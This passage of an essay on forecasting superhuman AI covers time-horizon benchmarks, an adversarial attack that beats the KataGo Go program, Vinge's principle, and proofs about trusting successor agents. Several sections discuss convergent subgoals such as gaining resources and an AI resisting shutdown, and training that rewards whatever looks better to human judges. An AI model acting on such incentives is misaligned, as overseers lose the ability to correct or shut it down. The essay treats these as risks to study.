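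Jones cautions that the smoothness may be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, which are also small games with a clear winner.

As an illustration only, suppose the Hex slope applied to chess. Closing the 1,300-point gap between Mac Hack and Kasparov would then require about 400 times as much computing power. That would take 17 years if computing power doubled every two years, but less than four if it grew fivefold each year, as it has recently in AI training. A forecaster who waits for AI to match an amateur before preparing for a champion may therefore have much less time than the chess record suggests.

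Jones also found that curves fitted to small Hex boards predicted those for larger ones, and that the error shrank as more boards went into the fit. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by about seven. If that held up to the common 11×11 board, perfect play there would take about 49 times as much computing power as on the 9×9 board. Forecasts beyond human level require the same kind of extrapolation, to problems harder than any in the data. It worked for Hex because the game can be played on boards of gradually increasing size. Few kinds of real work come in a graded series like this, and nobody has built one for diplomacy or drug discovery.

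### The Riemann hypothesis

The evidence against the cap argument is strongest in mathematics. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. No proof existed for a model to imitate. Alpoge's involvement makes it hard to say how much of the achievement belongs to the model, but mathematicians had tried without such a model for more than 160 years.

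The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and was originally 17.4 million lines long. Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Someone who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need over 16 years to read the original and about 26 days to read the shorter one. People did not have to read the original to know that it was correct, so in this case their reading speed limited neither the discovery nor the checking.

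This is good evidence against a cap at human level on problems where a program can check the answer. It is much weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because solving a problem is a single event that doesn't give a rate, and success on a famous problem gets far more attention than failure on the others.

### Work that no program can mark

When no program can check an answer, developers have to train on people's judgments instead, and a weaker version of the cap returns. People can often recognise a better plan or essay than they could have written, so the limit is the judges' skill at evaluating answers, which may be well above their skill at writing them. Beyond that limit, training rewards whatever looks better to the judges, whether or not it is better.

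The evidence so far fits a gap between work that a computer can score and other work. The accelerations that Epoch AI found in 2024 were mostly in programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted and where a computer can verify the result. Epoch AI cautions that other tasks may not have sped up as much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls its own test tasks "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no algorithm can score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's set. They also did substantially worse when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests on it.

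Models are also improving at this kind of task. Newsroom America reports that models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations for METR. That is hard to reconcile with METR's staff considering none of the designs useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Two grades a year apart are also too few to project a rate of improvement.

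Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the gap is enormous. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares three estimates of the time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate in September 2026. One, reconstructed from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, is 26.7 hours. The other two, based on how OpenAI's and Google's staff actually use AI, are about 12 and 9 minutes, which are shorter by factors of 133 and 177.

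The reconstruction is probably too high. METR's best measured horizon in November was 27 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, and in 2025 horizons at 80 per cent were five to seven times shorter than those at 50 per cent. The same ratio would put the 80 per cent horizon at around four or five hours, still about 20 times OpenAI's internal figure. Naam also considers the objection that employees sometimes give agents impossible tasks, which would lower the internal figures. Even after generous allowances, there is still a large difference between performance on tidy, checkable tasks and performance on the work researchers want done. This difference was measured at today's level of ability, which is mostly below that of the best humans, so whether progress on work that cannot be graded will slow near their level remains open.

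### Exams and time horizons near the top

An exam cannot measure ability beyond full marks, and in practice it stops distinguishing between systems slightly below that. If the answer key is wrong on 3 per cent of the questions, a system that is always right scores 97 per cent. Even with a perfect key, an exam separates strong systems poorly. A system that gets 1 question in 100 wrong has a 13 per cent chance of a perfect score on a 200-question exam, so it could tie with a system that makes a tenth as many errors.

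Combining many exams, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, postpones the problem for as long as people can write harder ones. The index's statistical model treats an improvement from 98 to 99 per cent on an exam as equal to one from 50 to 67 per cent, so a few disputed questions on an almost solved benchmark can greatly affect a model's score.

Time horizons have no fixed ceiling, but measuring them depends on people who can do the tasks. METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. The next model soon tested the limits of the enlarged set, which Cotra described as nearly saturated by March 2026.

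Better measurements at this end of the scale are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of work and easily cost a million dollars. With tasks of one working month, this would take 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of one person's work. And if model horizons double every few months, the tasks may be too short for the latest models by the time the specialists finish.

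Human time is also not a consistent measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relationship between the two. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The usual assumption held fairly well outside that range, but it can't be checked the same way for tasks longer than any in the data. The Riemann hypothesis can't be placed on the scale, because human effort since 1859 gives only a lower limit on the time needed to solve it.

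METR ran into all of these difficulties in its November 2026 report. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that were much longer and others that were more open-ended. On coding and optimisation tasks, which are the easiest to score automatically, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested, so those people's results no longer mark the top of the scale. The models still trail people on tasks such as designing evaluations, where staff have to read and grade each answer. Matt Putz, who contributed to the report, expects trends on the hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

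### What an Elo rating leaves out

Ratings from head-to-head contests need no answer key and no human participants, so they can go on rising indefinitely. The Elo system, which the chess world uses, turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score for player A:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. E is about 0.990 with a lead of 800 points and 0.999 with a lead of 1,200. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, so an E of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

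The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so it gives the stronger player the same expected score, 0.91, whether the players are beginners rated 600 and 1,000 or programs rated 3,200 and 3,600. A rating also doesn't show how far a player is from perfect play, except in a game like small-board Hex, where a perfect player exists for comparison. And it has no meaning outside the contest. If one AI system led another by 400 points at negotiation, we could tell which was likely to do better in a negotiation, but not how much better its deals would be or whether it could negotiate a peace treaty.

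Jones points out that the formula also assumes strength is transitive. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula implies that A will beat C even more often. But suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always chooses rock, one paper and one scissors. They would all end up with the same rating, so the formula would predict an even contest for every pair, although the winner of each game is certain.

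### Superhuman Go programs that amateurs can beat

Go contains such a circle. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how, in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The first successful attack exploited a technicality in how the game is scored, and many Go players were unimpressed. A later attack won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by trapping its stones.

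In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. A competent amateur would have seen the danger. KataGo kept playing elsewhere on the board until it could no longer save the ring.

The attacking program plays poorly enough that human amateurs can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats the amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle. People could also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,200 points below a program should win about one game in a thousand.

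KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The others were many rounds of training against new attackers and replacing KataGo's network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but the underlying weakness remained. Newly trained attackers beat all three defences in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of games, mostly with variations on the ring.

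KataGo is superhuman against opponents who try to play good Go, and ratings measure this average strength. The weakness shows that a system can exceed every human on average and still perform worse than amateurs in particular situations, even in a game with complete information and fixed rules. Nobody had predicted this failure from KataGo's rating or its training curve. Finding it took a program built to search for weaknesses, with unlimited practice against a fixed opponent. Someone who plans to rely on a superhuman system, or to defend against one, should therefore be wary of inferring its worst performance from its usual performance.

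### Finding errors without the right answer

People can sometimes tell that two answers contradict each other even when they cannot tell whether either is correct. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). Reflecting a chess position left to right usually makes no difference to play, so a sound program should evaluate both versions alike. They found positions where a superhuman chess program favoured one side on the original board and the other side on an equivalent one. They also asked GPT-4 to forecast sports records, and some of its forecasts had a record getting worse over time, which is impossible.

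Such checks put a lower limit on the error rate. If a system contradicts itself on 6 per cent of paired questions, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 3 per cent of all the answers are wrong. The checks don't set an upper limit, because a system that makes the same mistake in both versions of a question passes. For example, a program that called every chess position equal would pass the reflection test.

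In the Go games, KataGo's own estimates could have provided this kind of check. It estimated that it was almost certain to win until shortly before it lost the ring, when the estimate collapsed. An accurate estimate should seldom fall that far while the program plays the moves it prefers. But testers can check only the positions they think to examine, and KataGo had played millions of training games without encountering enough positions like the ones in these games to learn from them.

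## What can be predicted about an agent more capable than oneself

A forecaster has to describe a superhuman system's behaviour before anyone can test it for mistakes. Vernor Vinge came to doubt that anyone could do this when he failed to write a story about the first human with an artificially amplified mind. It was to be the sequel to "Bookworm, Run!", his published story about a chimpanzee with such a mind, and he regarded it as the important one. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that every writer who imagines a greater intelligence meets this problem, and that history would reach a point "where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

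A novelist whose character has a brilliant plan has to invent the plan, while a forecaster may only need to know whether it will work. Vinge's remark covers both tasks, but the argument behind it applies mainly to the novelist's.

### Vinge's principle

That argument, now known as Vinge's principle, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who could predict exactly what an agent would do in every situation in some domain could perform as well as the agent there, by doing whatever they predicted.
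2. The agent performs better in that domain than the observer can.
3. Therefore the observer cannot predict exactly what the agent will do in every situation.

According to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, someone who always knew where the chess program Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Deep Blue's programmers therefore had to give up the ability to predict its moves unaided in order to build a program that played better than they did.

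In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues by contradiction that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If someone could, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

The proof works only if "accurately" means exactly and every time. A club player can predict many of a grandmaster's moves, such as recaptures. If the player predicts 90 per cent of the grandmaster's moves, and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting all 40 moves in a game is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. The player can predict most of the grandmaster's moves without being able to play as well.

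An observer who is able to make the same decisions as an agent may still choose differently. A commenter on the forum post *more on predicting agents* gives the example of Alice, who favours teamwork, and Bob, who favours independence. Each can predict the other but thinks their own approach works better. If Bob's approach is better, Alice can predict him perfectly and still get worse results. So the principle limits what a predictor could achieve by copying, and an observer with poor judgment may predict an agent without learning from it.

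An agent can be hard to predict without being capable, so the principle doesn't work in reverse. The post suggests judging relative intelligence by which agent can predict the other, and illustrates this with agents that follow polynomials. For example, a predictor that can only draw straight lines observes an agent that squares its input. The agent returns 0 for 0 and 1 for 1, so the predictor expects 2 for 2, but the agent returns 4. The commenter who described Alice and Bob points out that, by this measure, nothing would count as more intelligent than a true random number generator.

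### Running the system and other aids

Arbital's version of the principle applies to an observer "without machine aid". A reader of the entry objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its calculations on paper. That is true in theory, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person working through one position a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. The principle therefore concerns what an observer can work out in the time available.

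Running a copy of the program is much faster, and it predicts the original's actions exactly if the copy receives the same inputs and uses the same random numbers. These conditions are easy to meet in chess but difficult to meet for an agent that negotiates with people, because the copy would need the same replies from them. A forecaster can't use this method for a system ten years away, because the program doesn't exist yet.

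Yampolskiy also cites two general limits on predicting programs. Rice's theorem says that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a given kind of behaviour. The theorem covers simple programs as well as capable ones, and people can still prove things about a particular program. The second limit is computational irreducibility, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea that people can find out what some processes do only by running them. But Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy quotes, found that some irreducible processes become predictable when the observer ignores small-scale detail. Similarly, an engineer can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

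### Why powerful predictors must be complex

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a mathematical result related to Vinge's principle in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He studied programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess each symbol before it appears. A program learns to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

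For every predictor, there is a sequence on which every guess it makes is wrong. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and outputting the other symbol after each guess. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 at the start and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat, the program outputs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

The program that generates the defeating sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor's complexity were well below n, the defeating sequence's would be below n too. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n.

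Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses doesn't help, because the program can output whichever symbol the predictor considers less likely. Legg notes that the result also holds for computing time, since reversing a guess takes almost no computation. An agent that has enough computing power to run its observer's prediction method, and gains from being unpredictable, can always defeat that method. This is a serious problem for anyone in conflict with a more capable agent, but it matters less when the agent has no reason to mislead the observer.

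Many individual sequences are much easier to predict than the theorem might suggest. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complex its beginning. Legg also describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, which should include the output of any practical machine. It tries every program up to n symbols long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. At n = 50 that takes up to about 5 × 10³⁰ steps, or 160,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. For real agents, then, computing time is a bigger obstacle than the predictor's complexity.

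Even someone with a very powerful predictor might be unable to prove how good it was. Legg shows that every consistent formal system has a complexity threshold, and that for any level above it, nobody can prove within the system that a particular predictor can predict every sequence up to that level. He puts this threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system. Above it, people would have to judge predictors by their track record.

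### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do next but confident of the result. In a thought experiment illustrating this, an observer watches Deep Blue play an ordinary club player and assigns a probability to each legal move before Deep Blue chooses. With 20 legal moves and no idea which one it will choose, the observer assigns each 5 per cent. These probabilities are well calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 moves will be played.

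A hypothetical program, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, using the probabilities the observer assigns to Deep Blue's moves. In every position, the observer therefore gives each move the same probability for both programs, but still expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

This would be a contradiction for someone who could work out every consequence of their beliefs. Probabilities for both players' moves in every position determine the probability of every complete game, and so of every result. The observer can't do that calculation, because 20 choices on each of 40 moves give about 10⁵² sequences, even without the opponent's replies. The observer's confidence about the result comes instead from knowing how Deep Blue chooses its moves.

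Suppose that one of the 20 moves in a position wins and the other 19 lose, but the observer can't tell which is which. RandomBlue finds the winning move one time in 20, while Deep Blue searches deeply enough to find it almost every time. The observer gives each move a 5 per cent chance of being played in both cases, but expects Deep Blue to play the winning move, whichever that is. An observer who could calculate as well as Deep Blue would know the winning move and give Deep Blue a nearly 100 per cent chance of playing it.

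For the same reason, a surprising move should raise the observer's estimate of Deep Blue's chances of winning and lower the estimate of RandomBlue's. Suppose Deep Blue can give away its queen, and the observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that this wins through some hidden combination and a 90 per cent chance that it loses. Deep Blue would play the move 95 per cent of the time if it wins and 1 per cent of the time if it loses. The overall probability that Deep Blue plays it is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.4 per cent. If Deep Blue does play it, the chance that the move wins rises to 0.095/0.104, or 91 per cent.

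RandomBlue also gives away its queen with probability 10.4 per cent, but equally often whether the move wins or loses. The observer therefore learns nothing about the position and still thinks the move has a 90 per cent chance of losing. Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. By that measure, Deep Blue's move produces about 2.6 bits of surprise about whether the sacrifice wins, and RandomBlue's produces none.

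### Probabilities for calculations nobody has run

Standard probability theory cannot describe the observer's ignorance in this example, because the rules of chess already determine which move wins. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) distinguishes this logical uncertainty from uncertainty about the world. A person can be unsure about both a coin toss they didn't see and whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, but more thinking can resolve only the uncertainty about the digit.

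In standard probability theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If a particular digit of pi is a 7, then any true mathematical statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. No real reasoner can meet this standard, so Garrabrant and colleagues looked for a weaker one that still rules out foolish beliefs.

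Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. Roughly, the prices are acceptable if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that an efficient strategy could detect, a trader could profit from it forever. They describe an algorithm that produces acceptable prices and prove that such prices have many properties of good reasoning.

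The prices come to reflect patterns long before anyone can check the individual cases. If there is no shortcut for computing very distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the algorithm learns to give those three outputs a total probability approaching 1 before the program has finished. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to trust later ones that he could not check.

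A forecaster could come to trust a more capable AI system in the same way, but Hardy had many similar claims and could check the early ones. The guarantees in *Logical Induction* also depend on feedback. In one example, a single unpredictable digit determines the truth of a whole block of statements, and each block is ten times as long as the last. A reasoner who correctly gives every statement a 50 per cent probability may then see a billion in a row turn out true. Forecasts about superhuman AI could be correlated in the same way, since one unexpected development can decide many questions at once, as the arrival of reasoning models did.

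The algorithm is also impractical, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, and its good properties may take an extremely long time to appear. Their work shows that one can, in principle, assign sensible probabilities to the results of calculations one can't carry out, but it doesn't provide a forecaster with the probabilities for a particular AI system.

### When the result is predictable

The observer's confidence that Deep Blue will win depends first on knowing its goal. If its programmers had designed it to lose, the same skill would make its defeat almost certain.

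Predicting an outcome from an agent's goal also requires confidence in the agent's competence. Yampolskiy writes that Deep Blue's developers could predict only that it would try to win, "and win it did". It won the 1997 rematch against Kasparov with two wins, one loss and three draws, but it had lost their 1996 match 4–2. Its goal was the same in both matches, so knowing the goal was not enough to predict which one it would win. A confident forecast requires the agent to be much more capable than whatever opposes it. If two agents far more capable than the observer have opposite goals, the observer can predict that both will try hard, but not which will succeed. The agent's advantage must also hold in the particular situation, as KataGo's losses to the ring attack showed.

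The domain must also be rich enough for greater ability to matter. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem rich if more computing power keeps producing better solutions. Noughts and crosses is not rich in this sense. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and a person can easily learn to play perfectly. Even a superintelligence can do no better than draw against such a person. The second premise of Vinge's principle is therefore false for this game, so the argument gives no reason to think the agent's moves are beyond the person's understanding.

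In rock-paper-scissors, a person who chooses by rolling a die will break even on average against any opponent, however intelligent. A wrong guess at a long random password gives no hint about the right one, so a more capable agent that can only guess has little advantage beyond speed.

These forecasts assume that the agent keeps to the rules. Arbital describes a hypothetical noughts-and-crosses program that turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The example is deliberately absurd, but it shows how a forecast can fail when an agent has options outside the game that the observer left out.

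### Strategies the observer cannot imagine

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when an observer can't hold all of its possible strategies in mind. The usual cause is the agent's greater intelligence, but a less intelligent agent can also surprise people by searching where they don't look. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a search program that Bird and Layzell used to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It was far less intelligent than its designers, but it found a solution in a part of the physical world they weren't considering.

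Arbital calls the condition strong when the agent uses facts that the observer doesn't know. Someone in the 11th century could understand cooling a house with river water, but they wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they wouldn't know the physics behind it. This makes it especially hard to set an upper limit on an agent's success. Someone from that time who listed every cooling method they could think of would have underestimated what was possible.

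It is still reasonable to set some limits on what a more capable agent could do. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that chemists know their subject well enough to say that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the laws of physics let us exclude some futures. The opposing argument is that people in the 10th century could not have said what would be impossible in the 20th, and we may be just as wrong to think we know the true laws.

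The case for limits on what a more capable agent can do is strong in chemistry, where the rules are well tested and follow from deeper physics. It is much weaker in human psychology, where people keep discovering unexpected ways to influence one another. And physical laws permit so much that ruling out faster-than-light travel, for example, answers few of the questions a forecaster is likely to ask.

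Conversely, an observer can infer an agent's competence from its work. Arbital's contributors, quoted by Yampolskiy, imagine finding a large alien machine. Hard metal pipes that keep their shape and superconducting cables that carry power efficiently would suggest capable designers, even if nobody knew what the machine was for. To make this inference, the observer must understand what at least some of the parts do. A medieval visitor might learn nothing from a sketch of an air conditioner but would be impressed by a working one, because they could feel the room cool.

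### When the goal is uncertain

Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, but developers of language models shape behaviour through training, so they have to infer any goals from what a model does. If they are unsure of the goal, they can't predict the result the way Deep Blue's programmers could.

People may still be able to predict a more capable agent's convergent subgoals, which are intermediate aims that help with many different final goals. Soares and Fallenstein, following the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, argue that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. They also argue that agents have a default incentive to preserve their own preferences, since an agent that came to want something else would stop working towards its present goal.

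Suppose an agent has one of ten goals, all equally likely, and more computing power would help with nine of them. An observer who expects the agent to pursue whatever helps can be 90 per cent confident that it will seek computing power, but only 10 per cent confident of any particular final goal.

Convergent subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, are a reason to watch for certain behaviour, but they are little help in predicting when it will appear or what form it will take. An agent has to understand its situation before it can act on the incentive to pursue them. *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of an AI resisting shutdown, which would have to know that it is a computer with an off-switch and reason backwards from its goals to the steps that serve them. Seeking resources also has drawbacks, and an agent with a modest goal may already have all it needs. Soares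 and Fallenstein describe these incentives as defaults and want to find designs that lack them.

Yampolskiy goes further and suggests that all such subgoals reduce to a drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. This doesn't follow from the usefulness of intelligence, because an agent that can already reach its goal gains nothing from becoming more intelligent.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, proposes predicting the outcome from the values that influential people are likely to hold when superintelligence arrives. For each set of values, some state of the world would satisfy it best, and Bostrom expects the world to settle into one of these states. Predicting people's values is a more familiar problem than predicting what a superintelligence will do. But the method works only if those people succeed in giving their values to the systems they build, and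 if conflict between rival systems doesn't prevent all of them from achieving their goals.

Knowing an agent's goal lets us predict only part of the outcome. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state, and that most have harmful side effects. In chess, the way a player wins harms nobody. But if an agent's goal is to make electricity cheaper, we can know that it will succeed without knowing what will happen to the land, rivers and jobs involved.

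### Approving a successor without knowing its actions

Designers have to decide whether to run a system before they know what it will do, and an AI system that rewrites its own code faces the same decision. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection* (2016), observes that Deep Blue's programmers approved it without knowing what moves it would make, because they understood how it searched for good ones. Similarly, a chess player who decides to think for another minute doesn't know what those thoughts will be, but expects them to help.

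Standard decision theory deals badly with the choice to create a more intelligent successor. Expected utility maximisation, the usual model of rational choice, picks the action with the best average result. The obvious way to calculate the result of creating such a successor is to work out what it would do, which Vinge's principle rules out. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends studying agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors in general terms. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces related problems to the assumption that an agent stands outside its environment and can model every detail of it.

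Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyse a simple agent that has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A component that nobody fully trusts can suggest a different action, but it must supply a proof that the expected result is at least as good as the fallback's. The agent acts on the suggestion only if the proof is valid. Anyone who trusts the axioms behind the proofs can conclude that the agent will do at least as well in expectation as its fallback, without knowing which actions it will take.

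The difficulty arises when this agent considers replacing itself with a successor of the same design. To show that the successor is safe, the agent must prove that everything the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the agent must prove that its own reasoning is sound. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends this result to show that such a system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

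An agent that assumes its own proofs are sound can prove anything, including that its successor's fallback is the worst possible action. Without that assumption, it cannot approve even an obviously safe rewrite of itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegation is demanding because the agent has to accept in advance every judgment its successor might make, which requires much more than accepting a single judgment.

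Too much trust also leads to bad decisions. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. Waiting therefore seems safe. The future self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

One partial solution uses a stack of formal systems in which each can prove that the one below it is reliable. An agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times. A better solution uses an infinite sequence of systems in which each can prove that the next is reliable about certain kinds of statement, such as "the AI does not destroy the world before a given time". This allows any number of rewrites, but Fallenstein and Soares still regard the general problem as open.

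Reasoning with beliefs or probabilities instead of proofs doesn't automatically avoid these problems. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents use them to reason about themselves, and proposes two that do not. Fallenstein and Soares report that an early probabilistic system fell into almost the same endless delay as the agent with the button. Logical induction does better in one respect, because it comes to treat its future prices as more reliable than its present ones without contradiction.

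Löb's theorem doesn't stop people from trusting an AI system, because they can assess it by its record as well as by proofs. They can also borrow from Fallenstein and Soares's design by checking each action against a safe alternative, which can guarantee a minimum standard even when nobody can foresee the actions. The guarantee is only as good as the description of the world that the proofs use. Programmers can write down the complete rules of chess, but nobody has described an economy or a human body completely enough to prove that an unfamiliar plan is safe.

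## The analogy with other species

Popular accounts of superhuman AI seldom mention formal proofs. They usually compare people with animals:

1. Chimpanzees and gorillas could not have foreseen what humans would do.
2. Humans may stand to a more capable AI as chimpanzees stand to humans.
3. Therefore humans cannot foresee what such an AI would do.

The conclusion goes further than Vinge's principle, which rules out only exact prediction. A club player who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move still knows what a chess move is. A chimpanzee that watches surveyors mark out a road through its forest has no concept of a map, a contract or a lorry. It would not gain these concepts by watching for longer, and it cannot notice that it lacks them. If humans were in the same position, our forecasts could leave out the most important events and still seem complete to us.

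The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggests that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Cook (2026) applies the analogy to AI in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, writing that by definition nobody will have any idea what a superintelligence can do. He adds that it will probably care as little about people as people care about ants or spiders.

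### Prediction and power

Cook moves from a claim about prediction to one about how a stronger party treats a weaker one. Many writers use the comparison with animals only to make the second kind of claim. *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla* (Cocke, 2026) recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* (2014) by observing that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) reasons that intelligence gives humans power over other species, and that humans are trying to build systems more intelligent than themselves. The puzzle for him is how humans can keep power indefinitely over something more powerful than they are.

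Russell thinks people will fail to anticipate some of the harm such systems could do. But his main concern is a machine that competently pursues an objective people specified badly. His remedy is to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want, which depends little on better forecasting.

Power and unpredictability can occur separately. A prisoner may know the guards' routine to the minute and still be unable to leave. A housefly's path is very hard to predict, but the fly has almost no power over people. So the plight of gorillas is not evidence that they cannot predict people. Experiments would be needed to find out whether they can.

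### What great apes anticipate

Captive apes predict some human behaviour well. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a seated person fed a chimpanzee, then stood up and turned towards a second bucket of food some metres away. The chimpanzees rushed to that bucket to meet the person there. When a walkie-talkie sounded from the same direction just before the person stood up, the chimpanzees stayed where they were for longer. The person moved the same way both times, so the chimpanzees seem to have taken the purpose of the movement into account.

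Predicting someone who is mistaken is harder, because the predictor has to set aside what it knows to be true. Apes had repeatedly failed tests of this until *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) adapted a method designed for human infants. The researchers showed short films to 41 apes (19 chimpanzees, 15 bonobos and 7 orangutans) and tracked where they looked. In one film, a character in a gorilla suit hides a man's stone in one of two boxes while the man watches. The man leaves, and the character takes the stone away. When the man returns and walks towards a point midway between the boxes, an ape that expects him to act on his false belief should look first at the box where he thinks the stone is.

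Projeto GAP's *Humans aren't the only great apes that can 'read minds'* reports that 22 of the 30 apes shown this film looked at the boxes, and 17 of those looked first at the one the man would wrongly choose. If the 22 had looked at random, the chance of at least 17 looking first at that box would have been less than 1 per cent. A second film, in which the character itself hid in one of two haystacks, gave similar results.

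Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, praises the design but notes that the apes might have used a simple rule, such as "agents search for things where they last saw them". Kano et al. (2019), in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, tested this with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some apes had learned at close range that it was opaque, and others that they could see through it. Both groups then watched the same film, in which the object moved while a person stood behind such a barrier. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque expected the person to search in the wrong place. Because the film was the same, a rule about what was visible in it could not explain the difference.

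In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, apes also acted on such differences when they could help a person open a box. But the evidence from eye movements is somewhat fragile. According to *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing*, many studies using the same method failed to reproduce the original finding in human infants. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* lists small samples among the reasons to expect replication problems in ape research more widely.

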